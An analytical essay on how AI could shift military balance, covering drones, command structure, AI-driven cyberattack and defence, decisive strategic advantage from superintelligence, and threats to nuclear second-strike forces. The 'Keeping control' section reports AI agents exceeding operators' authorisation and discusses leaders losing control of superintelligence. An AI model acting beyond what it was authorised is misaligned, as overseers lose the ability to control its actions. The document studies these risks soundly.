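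The RAND researchers also give a mathematical reason to think finding has limits. Combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method always solves it quickly, and the time needed can grow explosively as the problem gets larger. A superintelligence would also be limited to analysing the information it has.

The point about missing information is sound, but the one about NP-hardness is weaker than it seems, because it concerns the worst case and computers routinely find good approximate answers to many NP-hard problems. A also needs only to find enough launchers, not to have a perfect picture of the battlefield. The American and Israeli campaign, in which Iran lost about 60 per cent of its launchers, shows how much a force that is good at finding them can achieve. But Iran had no air force that could stop drones and aircraft from searching repeatedly. Against a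 rival that could shoot down the sensors, RAND's more cautious view is more convincing.

Effective hiding would also weaken RAND's argument for quantity. The square law applies when a large force can see its enemies and concentrate its fire on them. If deception made targets hard to find, battles would be closer to the linear law, under which A's 100 excellent aircraft beat B's 400. So if a military follows RAND's advice and invests in both mass and deception, an enemy's deception might make its mass less useful.

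### Centralised against decentralised command

AI could make military command more centralized or less. A headquarters whose software can process every report might try to direct each company and aircraft itself, while a small unit with its own AI might no longer need orders from above.

Burdette and colleagues expect mission command, which leaves decisions to lower ranks, to remain the best arrangement. ScienceBlog explains that this is because headquarters and units in the field know different things. For example, a company commander can see that a bridge is down, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are coming from the north. AI helps both think faster but doesn't give either the other's information. The researchers state this view more firmly than their view on quantity, writing that mission command "will" remain desirable.

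Poor communications strengthen the case. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. Software that waits for headquarters would then be useless when a unit needs it. Headquarters are also good targets. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends replacing large headquarters staffs with smaller ones that use AI, because China plans to disrupt American command networks with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes.

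Mission command, which delegates decisions to lower-ranking officers, should suit the United States better than China. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…*, find a tension in Chinese military writings. The PLA expects future war to place growing demands on human decision-makers, which is a reason to delegate, but delegation fits badly with the Communist Party's control over its officers.

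AI might give the PLA a way out of this difficulty. A general who doesn't trust his captains could put the same approved AI adviser in every unit. Each copy would assess the local situation as headquarters wished, even with the radio jammed. China would get much of the speed of mission command without having to trust its junior officers. This is a serious problem for RAND's argument, which assumes that decentralising means delegating decisions to people. But identical copies share the same blind spots, so an enemy that learned to fool one could fool them all, and the captains would have to be good enough to notice when the AI had been fooled.

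In this competition, a military's willingness to delegate matters more than having a better model. If A has the best AI but its headquarters insists on approving every move, A could easily be slower than B.

### Cyberattack and cyber defence

Attackers have long had a structural advantage in cyberspace, because software contains mistakes and an intruder may need only one, while the defender has to protect everything. AI can help both sides find these mistakes faster.

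Burdette and colleagues think that defenders could benefit more in the long term, because AI can help programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. They add that attackers will always be able to get into some networks. A defensive AI can also be attacked, and an enemy who took it over would control the network it guards. Few researchers have studied such attacks. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), written for the British Foreign Office, says that most work on military AI focuses on the benefits of systems that work properly.

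In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also published by RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) is more worried about attack. Cyberattacks have mostly had smaller effects than strategists expected. He thinks the main constraint has been a shortage of expert hackers, which AI can relieve.

The two RAND publications conflict less than they seem to, because Burdette and colleagues' prediction is about the long term. New software with fewer flaws doesn't fix the old software in ships and radars that a military will use for decades. Until the military repairs or replaces that old software, better tools for finding flaws are likely to help attackers more than defenders.

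Model quality matters unusually much in cyberattacks. Suppose B's software has 100 flaws, and B uses a model that finds and fixes 95 of them. If A attacks with an identical model that can find only the same 95, it has no flaws left to exploit. If A has a slightly better model that can find 98, it can exploit the three that B missed, and it may need only one. In practice, two runs of the same model find somewhat different flaws, so B wouldn't be completely safe even if the models were equally good. But a small lead can still make a large difference, whereas a drone that is slightly better at recognising tanks destroys only slightly more of them.

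Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary, concludes that the first mover in AI and cyber has an advantage that is "significant but perishable". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says this holds whether AI turns out to favour attack or defence. A state that moves first can repair its own systems before others attack them. It can also plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's software and use them later as a deterrent.

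The defensive value of AI that finds network flaws depends on how quickly a military can fix them. If A's model finds the flaws in A's own networks in month 0 and B has an equally good model in month 7, A has seven months to fix them before B could find them too. If the repairs take nine months, A's networks will be exposed for two months.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The best-known case of a government using such a model involves Anthropic's Mythos, which the company gave to only a few organisations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. In April 2026 Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, was using an early version. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then trying to stop using Anthropic's products. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*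 adds that British intelligence had access through the UK's AISI.

The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations" and that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the agency. One person close to the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA at the same time*, it was unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in a live campaign, and the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report.

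Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours to get into "almost all" of the country's classified systems. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official cited in Finley (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time.

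The two accounts describe very different abilities. A flaw is only a possible way in. An attacker still has to write code to exploit it, reach the machine, move from there to something important and do damage at a useful moment. The official's account is safer to rely on because the official was describing the test rather than repeating a colleague's summary of it, though an official also has reasons to play down a weakness in American systems. Neither account includes the number of systems the model failed against.

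Mythos may not have given the United States much of a lead either. More than 100 security experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, told the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reports. Many of them were using other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. The experts wanted restrictions on Anthropic's models lifted, so they had a reason to understate what the models could do. But in AISI's tests, Chinese open-weight models were only months behind on cyber tasks, which also suggests a small lead.

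A state can lose its advantage through a political dispute before a rival catches up. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA lost access to Mythos during Anthropic's dispute with the government.

The defensive results are easier to confirm, because companies can check a flaw and repair it. TechSpot reports that, according to Anthropic, the organisations with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Every repair protects ordinary users, but it also closes a hole that an intelligence agency might have wanted to keep. A forerunner can't use the same discovery fully for both attack and defence, because once it publishes a repair, its rivals can install it too.

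### From a simulated network to a military one

Researchers often measure an AI's hacking ability on a simulated network called a cyber range. A range lets them compare models safely under the same conditions, but a high score may be weak evidence that a model could hack a well-defended military network.

Attacking a military network differs from attacking a simulated one mainly in what happens after a failure. Suppose an AI takes over a simulated network in 30 per cent of its attempts. If nobody is defending it, the AI can keep trying, and in ten independent attempts it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On a military network, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could disconnect the machine and repair the flaw. The AI would then get only one attempt, so its chance of success would stay at 30 per cent, even if the military network were no harder to take over.

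Breaking into a military's most secret networks would probably be harder for an enemy than it was in the NSA's test. Militaries keep these networks separate from the internet, so an attacker first needs a spy, an infected device or a careless supplier. Much of the software inside is unfamiliar to outsiders. In the NSA's test, the owners of the systems were also helping, which an enemy couldn't expect.

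A wartime attack also has to work on a particular day. If B has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering A's hidden access to B's network, A has only a 28 per cent chance of still having it after a year. A would have to guess which of its hidden ways in had survived, because testing them might reveal them to B. This makes hidden access a weaker deterrent than Danzig suggests, unless A keeps renewing it.

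A range can still underestimate the danger. Military networks contain old equipment that nobody has updated, and their defenders make mistakes that no designer would think to simulate. An attacker with plenty of computing power can also run thousands of copies of a model against different targets and needs only a few of them to succeed. So although results from a range are good evidence that one model is better than another, they are a poor guide to how many ships or radars an attacker could disable in a war.

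### Where being ahead counts

Some applications only need AI that is good enough. Once a drone can follow a tank without its pilot, a better model adds little, and the number of drones matters more. Such applications mostly help states that can manufacture in large quantities. A forerunner in AI has a real advantage in applications where the better model beats the worse one directly, as when one side finds a flaw that the other side's software missed.

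| Application | What holds it back | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drones | Production and quick redesign | Any state with factories |
| Decoys and false signals | Production and planning | Any state with factories, above all one defending its own territory |
| Picking real targets out of sensor data | Model quality, sensors that survive, and enough missiles | The forerunner, until decoys multiply |
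| Advising commanders | Trust and willingness to delegate | The better-organised military |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Model quality and computing power | The forerunner, probably for months at a time |
| Repairing its own software | The time each repair takes | The forerunner, if it repairs faster than rivals catch up |

The applications that favour the forerunner are mostly those in which its advantage runs out soonest. It has to keep finding new flaws in rivals' systems as they repair the old ones, and keep improving its targeting software as rivals' decoys get better. A lead in drone production lasts longer, because a rival can copy a program in a day but needs months or years to build factories.

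A forerunner can combine good software with large numbers, though. Suppose A matches B's 400 aircraft with 400 cheap ones, and its better software makes each just 20 per cent more effective. Under the square law, A wins with about 163 left, whereas it lost all its aircraft when it had 100 that were each nine times as good as B's. To benefit from its lead in AI models in a battle like this, A should put them into large numbers of ordinary machines, so it needs factories as much as B does.

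## Whether superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage

Today's AI gives the leading developer an edge in a few applications, usually for only months. The first state to use superintelligence to develop weapons could pull decades ahead of its rivals in every kind of warfare, because the machines would be much better than human scientists. Some prominent people in the AI industry expect this, and they want democracies to develop superintelligence first.

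### What makes an advantage decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a sceptic who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". State A could win nearly any battle against state B and still lack this advantage if it could not control a third state or stop B from inventing something better. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, dominating the world may take much more than the power to destroy it.

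Bostrom's definition is hard to apply because nobody has ever dominated the world. Pimpale proposes a more practical test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A state has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so.

By Pimpale's test, a weapon gives a government a decisive advantage only if the government is willing to use it, which excludes some very powerful weapons. For example, from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people an attack would kill.

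### The argument in four premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the boldest case for a decisive advantage in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He says a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

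Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more cautious proposal the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer to share the benefits with countries that support it. In June 2026 he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

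Mateusz treats both men as describing Bostrom's decisive advantage. That is fair to Aschenbrenner but less so to Amodei, whose coalition relies partly on bargaining and might have only a temporary lead. To get from a lead in AI to dominance, though, either of them needs something like these premises:

1. Automated research turns a lead of months in AI into years or decades of military technology.
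2. The leader can build the new weapons in quantity before its rivals catch up.
3. The leader keeps control of its AI systems.
4. Victory in battle, or the threat of it, gives the leader political control.

The conclusion is less likely than any one of the premises. If each of the four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the conclusion has only about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴). Faster economic growth is a separate route to dominance, so the total probability of dominance could be higher.

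### From months of lead to decades of technology

Military research could be rapid because AI could supply so many researchers. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of one model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If there were 100 million copies, he suggests, 10 million could work on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so the copies could pursue them at the same time.

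Estimates of how much AI could speed up science tend to be around tenfold. Amodei thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast. Pruet and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing as a hypothetical example, and they quote the goal of Microsoft's chief executive to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. None of these figures is a measurement, and Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They also cite Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could slow science down by making wrong theories predict well enough that scientists keep using them.

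Even if research went ten times as fast, the United States' average lead over China of about seven months would be worth less than six years of military progress at the old pace. Aschenbrenner describes the technological gap of 1991 as 20 to 30 years. A tenfold speed-up would produce a gap of that size from a lead of two or three years, but with a seven-month lead, research would have to go 34 to 51 times as fast. Amodei's comparison with swordsmen requires a similar speed-up. If we count only the last century of military progress before 1945, a three-year lag would have to be worth 100 years, so research would have to go about 33 times as fast.

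Faster thinking may not speed up research that much, because experiments take time. Amodei lists several things that limit how far intelligence can speed up research, including hardware, materials, missing data and the laws of physics. Suppose experiments and tests take a share *p* of research time. If AI does all the thinking 100 times as fast but can't shorten the experiments and tests, research as a whole goes 1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/100) times as fast.

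| Share of research time AI can't shorten | Overall speed-up | Value of a 7-month lead | Value of a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.0 times | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| 20 per cent | 4.8 times | 2.8 years | 10 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.2 times | 5.4 years | 18 years |
| 1 per cent | 50 times | 29 years | 101 years |

A seven-month lead therefore becomes a gap of decades only if AI can shorten almost all of the work, including the tests. Amodei would reply that the share of work AI can shorten isn't fixed. AI could run many experiments at once, choose better ones or invent faster instruments, and he expects it to get around most bottlenecks eventually. This makes a large speed-up over ten years quite plausible, but it helps much less in a seven-month race, because building the new instruments takes up some of that time.

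### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The lead might grow if AI improved AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from much better ones. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that AI did 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. The same month, Amodei wrote, in an essay that Lockwood excerpts, that current AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation by itself.

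These claims come from a company that sells AI programmers, but even if they are accurate, programming is only part of AI research. If programming used to take 40 per cent of a team's time and AI now does nine-tenths of that work, the team saves 36 per cent of its time and works about 1.6 times as fast. People still have to choose the experiments and wait for computers to run them.

That is a substantial gain, but the feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining, which would require each improvement to produce another at least as large. If a gain of 10 points in research ability leads to a further 8 points, then 6.4, and so on, the total gain levels off at 50 points unless people supply new ideas. If each gain were slightly larger than the last, progress would accelerate without new ideas from people. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI would probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than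 people imagine, because extra intelligence adds less and less once something else limits progress.

The military balance depends on how long the acceleration takes compared with the leader's head start. Pimpale expects systems like today's to need months or years to become strongly superintelligent, since they require lengthy training. If the acceleration takes six months and B is seven months behind A, A finishes before B starts. If it takes two years, B starts when A is less than a third of the way through, and both sides improve rapidly for most of the period.

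B might also steal what it needs. The Gillis' work on fighter aircraft suggests that unwritten know-how would protect the leader, but Aschenbrenner thinks China already has the engineering skill for large training runs, and that someone could explain the missing algorithms in a one-hour call. By his account, then, an American lead would survive only if the laboratories became much better at keeping secrets.

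### Building the weapons in time

New designs don't change the military balance until factories turn them into weapons. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build ever more robot factories, until the leader can make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He thinks economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year.

Growth of 30 per cent a year would be very fast for an economy but slow for a race. If A needs 100,000 of a new interceptor and its first factory makes 1,000 a month, it would take more than four years to make enough at that growth rate. It would take about 33 months if output doubled every year, and 14 months if it doubled every three months. To finish within seven months, A would have to double its output roughly every five weeks. A government can expand production of one weapon more easily than a whole economy because it can convert existing factories, but conversion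 also takes time.

The weapon also has to work, and Pimpale notes critics' concerns that it may need slow and costly physical experiments, may fail when first tried outside the laboratory, and may be hard to fit into existing forces. AI could simulate many of the tests, but a simulation of a new material can only be as accurate as the measurements it is based on.

Mass production might favour the state that is behind in AI. If the leader invents a weapon and the follower steals the design, the follower could end up with more of the weapons. According to Aschenbrenner, China added roughly as much electricity capacity in about ten years as the United States has in total.

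Some attacks would require little manufacturing. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries by hacking them, or that a modest number of drones could threaten every enemy leader. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) also thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin in hacking, but he doubts that this would leave an enemy defenceless. He points out that Russia did not disable Ukraine, despite having every reason to use its full cyber arsenal, and that AI has no reliable way into systems disconnected from other networks. The Russian example involves human hackers, so it is weak evidence about the best attack a superintelligence could devise. The physical separation of networks is a better reason for doubt, because an attacker has to get a person or a device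 across the gap.

### Keeping control

A gains nothing from a superintelligence that ignores its orders. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded what their operators had authorised. Those incidents show that AI which usually obeys can still act on its own, though not that it could take over a state. Armed forces would need much more reliable AI than most businesses do. If A ran 10,000 military agents and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of seriously exceeding its orders, A should expect about three such breaches a month.

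A could have people approve every important action, but it would then lose much of the speed that made the AI valuable. It could also delay deployment until it trusted the system. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader may need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. That pause would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months and a seven-month lead to one month.

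For a state with a short lead, keeping control of its AI therefore conflicts with turning the lead into better weapons. Aschenbrenner accepts this, so he wants the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of about two years. If they were only two months ahead, he expects fear of China would keep them from slowing down for safety.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He says it would almost certainly lead China to race too, and both sides would cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about whether extra time would solve the problem. A longer lead makes everyone safer if engineers can learn to control superintelligence in six months, but otherwise the leader would only be the first to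 lose control.

A might try to avoid this problem by using superintelligence only to design weapons, and having people check the designs before building anything. That would remove the danger of an AI agent firing without permission. But checking takes time, and engineers could miss a fault in a design they don't fully understand. In his January memo, Hegseth judged "imperfect alignment" a smaller risk than moving too slowly. His view may be reasonable for software that drafts plans, but it is hard to defend for AI that designs a country's whole arsenal.

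### Would a lead of decades win the war?

Weisiger argues that even a state that does everything right and enters a war with much better AI would struggle to win decisively, because opponents behave unpredictably, defences adapt and weapons run out.

Unpredictability protects a weaker player from a smarter one. Suppose state B can put its reserves in the north or the south, and state A can attack in either place. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning where the reserves are absent and a 20 per cent chance where they are present. If B decides by tossing a coin, A wins 50 per cent of the time, however clever it is. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had understood sooner, they could have surrounded the attackers. AGI might find the plan with the best odds, but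 that plan could still fail.

The coin protects B much less if A also has better weapons. If those weapons gave A a 99 per cent chance against the undefended sector and 90 per cent against the reserves, A would win 94.5 per cent of the time. If A's sensors could locate the reserves, the coin would be useless. So Weisiger's argument works well against an opponent that is only smarter, but not against one whose weapons are also decades ahead.

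A smarter side might also set traps that its opponent can't foresee. Pruet and colleagues describe moves that look good at first and turn out badly only many steps later. If A can reliably plan twelve steps ahead and B only eight, A can set a trap that closes at the tenth step. It is uncertain how often war allows such planning. Amodei points out that in a chaotic system even enormous computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead, and a battle involving thousands of frightened people is probably closer to such a system than to chess.

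Weisiger draws his evidence of adaptation from Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jammers and nets. But adapting takes time, and if A were decades ahead, its weapons might destroy most of B's army in a few days, before B could study them. However, B can take some of the best countermeasures before the war, such as digging in, spreading out its forces and keeping its networks separate. These wouldn't stop every future weapon, but they don't require B to know exactly what A has invented.

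Whether A has a supply problem depends on its factories. Weisiger expects that in a war between major powers, firepower would quickly destroy any system, so A would have to keep replacing its best machines. If A has only a few hundred of them, B can hope to outlast them. The objection fails if A has the self-expanding robot factories that Aschenbrenner describes.

Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between militaries that use it effectively and those that don't, and that an unprepared force shouldn't fight an elite one in a conventional war. He expects smaller gains against an advanced military that lacks only AGI. Aschenbrenner imagines a much bigger gap, with today's weapons on the follower's side and those of 2050 or later on the leader's. Weisiger gives good reasons to doubt that the first AGI would quickly produce such a gap, but weaker reasons to think that B could withstand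 it.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Biddle found that the two sides in a land war have usually had similar technology, so there are few historical tests of what such a gap would do. The Gulf War is Aschenbrenner's main example of a larger difference. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to prepare its defences. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as the defenders of such positions, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with no clear advantage in numbers. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

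Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's victory over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The Iraqis could understand all of these technologies, which matters to his argument because it means superintelligence wouldn't have to invent anything miraculous to give one state a decisive advantage.

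Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, rejected this explanation long before anyone applied it to AI. He also rejected the main alternative, which blamed Iraqi failings such as poor morale and training. In the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he said that the best explanation for the coalition's extraordinarily low losses was an interaction between skill and technology, in which each increased the other's effect. For example, a tank crew that can see in the dark will find enemy tanks much more easily if the enemy has hidden them badly.

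Suppose an attacker would lose 40 of its 100 tanks against an enemy with equal technology and skill. With either better technology or better skill alone, it would lose 25. With both, it would lose one. Someone who saw only the battle where the attacker had both advantages might credit technology with saving 39 tanks, but the same technology would have saved only 15 against an equally skilled enemy. It would be just as wrong to credit skill with all 39.

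If Biddle is right, the United States shouldn't expect a technological lead like the one it had in 1991 to produce a similar victory over a well-trained Chinese army. China may also have overestimated technology's role in the Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents mention the quality of personnel but mainly emphasise joint operations and the idea that new technology had revolutionised war.

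Aschenbrenner could reply that skill can't make up for a large enough technological gap, since even the best swordsmen lose to machine guns. He could also reply that superintelligence would improve skill as well as weapons, by planning operations and training crews. The interaction Biddle describes would then make A's advantage larger. But B's weaker AI would help its officers too, and A's soldiers would still have to use their new weapons well. The Gulf War supports the claim that a large technological gap *can* be decisive, but it is poor evidence that a 20-year gap is enough against a competent opponent.

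### From victory to political control

The coalition of 1991 also had a limited aim, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and it left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 the United States overthrew him, but Weisiger observes that it failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq or Afghanistan, and not for lack of military strength. Iraq was weaker relative to the United States in 2003 than in 1991. The United States failed the second time because it wanted to decide how Iraqis were governed, which takes much more than destroying an army.

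Mateusz adds Vietnam and a more extreme case, North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal. Its inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted many attempts at contact. North Sentinel is a weak example of the limits of power, because outsiders have little to gain there and could easily overpower the islanders if they were willing to kill them. But it shows that control depends partly on what the stronger side is prepared to do.

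AI could also make it easier to occupy a conquered country. Occupying armies have struggled because they had too few soldiers and didn't know who was fighting them. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robot police, constant surveillance and nearly perfect lie detectors as tools that would let a dictator rule his own people permanently. A conqueror could use the same tools abroad. Weisiger thinks that AI propaganda would make occupied people suspicious and harden their resistance. That is a good objection to ruling by persuasion, but a weaker one against a ruler who can watch everyone and doesn't need their consent.

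A state is therefore most likely to succeed at occupation if it is willing to use methods that Amodei's democratic coalition would have to reject. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both hope to avoid occupying anyone. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on dangerous technology. Amodei wants to isolate adversaries until accepting similar terms is better for them than refusing.

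A deal like this could satisfy Pimpale's test without occupation if the rivals actually stopped developing stronger technology. But A would need to know what was happening inside B's data centres, which could conflict with any promise not to interfere. A would also have to make the deal worth keeping for as long as B could break it in secret.

### What a forerunner's strategy can change

A government can build laboratories and test ranges early, give military research enough computing power, and protect its algorithms. These measures help convert a lead in AI into better weapons. However, they can't guarantee a gap of decades, because a government can't decide how long a new alloy takes to fail under stress or make AI improve itself if the feedback is too weak.

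Production is easier to influence. Factories, spare parts and stocks of materials would help A if superintelligence arrived and would still be useful if it didn't, as would good networks and well-trained crews. A state that neglects them because it expects superintelligence to solve everything could be ahead in research but unable to use the results.

The pace of development affects control most directly. A can slow down to test its systems, and a longer lead gives it more time to do so. If the United States extended its lead to 18 months, as Scharre thinks possible, and then spent six of them on safety, it would still be 12 months ahead. At ten times the old pace, that equals about ten years of military progress. This would be a formidable advantage, but only half the lower estimate of the gap in 1991.

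A also chooses its political aims, and these determine how large an advantage it needs. Defending an ally takes a smaller advantage than disarming B, and disarming B takes a smaller one than governing it. Even the modest aim of making B accept limits on its AI becomes much harder if B can respond with nuclear weapons.

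## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

State A could lead in every other kind of weapon and still lose its largest cities if state B fired back with nuclear missiles. A *second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. To have one, B needs only some nuclear weapons that A can't destroy and a way to launch them, even if A has better technology and more warheads.

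*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls an advantage that leaves the rival's nuclear forces intact "subnuclear dominance" and one that cancels them a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance gives only limited power over the rival. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together are about a thousand times as rich as North Korea. Yet Washington can't dictate to Russia or North Korea on the matters they care about most. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who gave these examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours, thinks the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk.

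His co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, listed three ways A could take away B's second strike. A could destroy all of B's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the networks that carry B's launch orders, or shoot down the missiles B fired back.

### Missiles in silos

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, *counterforce*. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making such attacks much more likely to succeed. Their clearest example is the missile silo. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017, according to their policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security). If A fires two warheads at each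 of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, A destroys on average about 34 silos at the 1985 rate and 198 at the 2017 rate.

B can respond by launching on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack, so that A's warheads hit empty silos. A land-based missile takes just under half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. Launching on warning costs B little money, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Putting more weapons where A can't find them is safer.

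### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, including radar, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and shipping noise masks it. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might help navies find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that scans the surface for wakes.

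Pimpale expects a large constellation of radar satellites to expose moving submarines by their wakes. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, are much more doubtful. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A captain can defeat this method by going slowly and staying deep, because a submarine at 5 knots and a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

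Pimpale also suggests satellites with lasers, which could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres. This is harder to dismiss, but cloud would block the lasers. He also accepts that only underwater drones could follow a submarine continuously, and today's drones can't operate for long or communicate secretly over long distances. B could sabotage them, or confuse them with decoys that play recordings of a submarine. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors help to protect them.

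Submarines have been vulnerable before. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to Lieber and Press. Soviet submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was better at this than people usually acknowledge, but says it was never good enough for a "splendid" first strike, one that would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. The Soviet Union also had more than a thousand missiles in silos, which American submarines couldn't reliably destroy at the time.

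### Undersea sensing ten times faster

In a paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. It plans to use the class until late in the century, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). In the OpenAI scenario, before the last of the twelve submarines had gone on its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level the navy expected when the class retired.

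The speed-up would make submarines vulnerable only if it lasted a decade and a century of ordinary research were enough to make the oceans searchable, which physics may not allow. Someone would then have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans. The scenario also omits advances in hiding submarines, although the same AI could help design quieter submarines and better decoys.

Pruet and colleagues call the example "not purely speculative". Researchers are using AI to pick out faint magnetic signals under the sea. AI also shows promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use in the field. But nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. If research merely doubled in speed, sensing would reach in 2040 the level people had expected in 2050, and navies could plan for that.

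The scenario is most useful as a warning that sensors could improve faster than a navy can redesign its fleet when a submarine takes eleven years to build. The navy can change its decoys and patrol routes much faster.

### The odds of finding ten submarines

A would have to find every one of B's submarines, because each could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If B has 10 submarines at sea and A finds each one independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Even with a probability of 0.99, the chance is about 10 per cent.

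This calculation assumes that A's chance of finding each submarine doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. That assumption would fail if A relied on a single sensing breakthrough, because it would be using the same sensors and software to look for all ten. The method would probably find the whole fleet if it worked, but it might find nothing if B had learned to fool it. The table compares independent searches with the extreme case in which A finds either all ten submarines or none.

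| Chance of finding any given submarine | At least one escapes, if the searches are independent | At least one escapes, if A finds all or none |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 40 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

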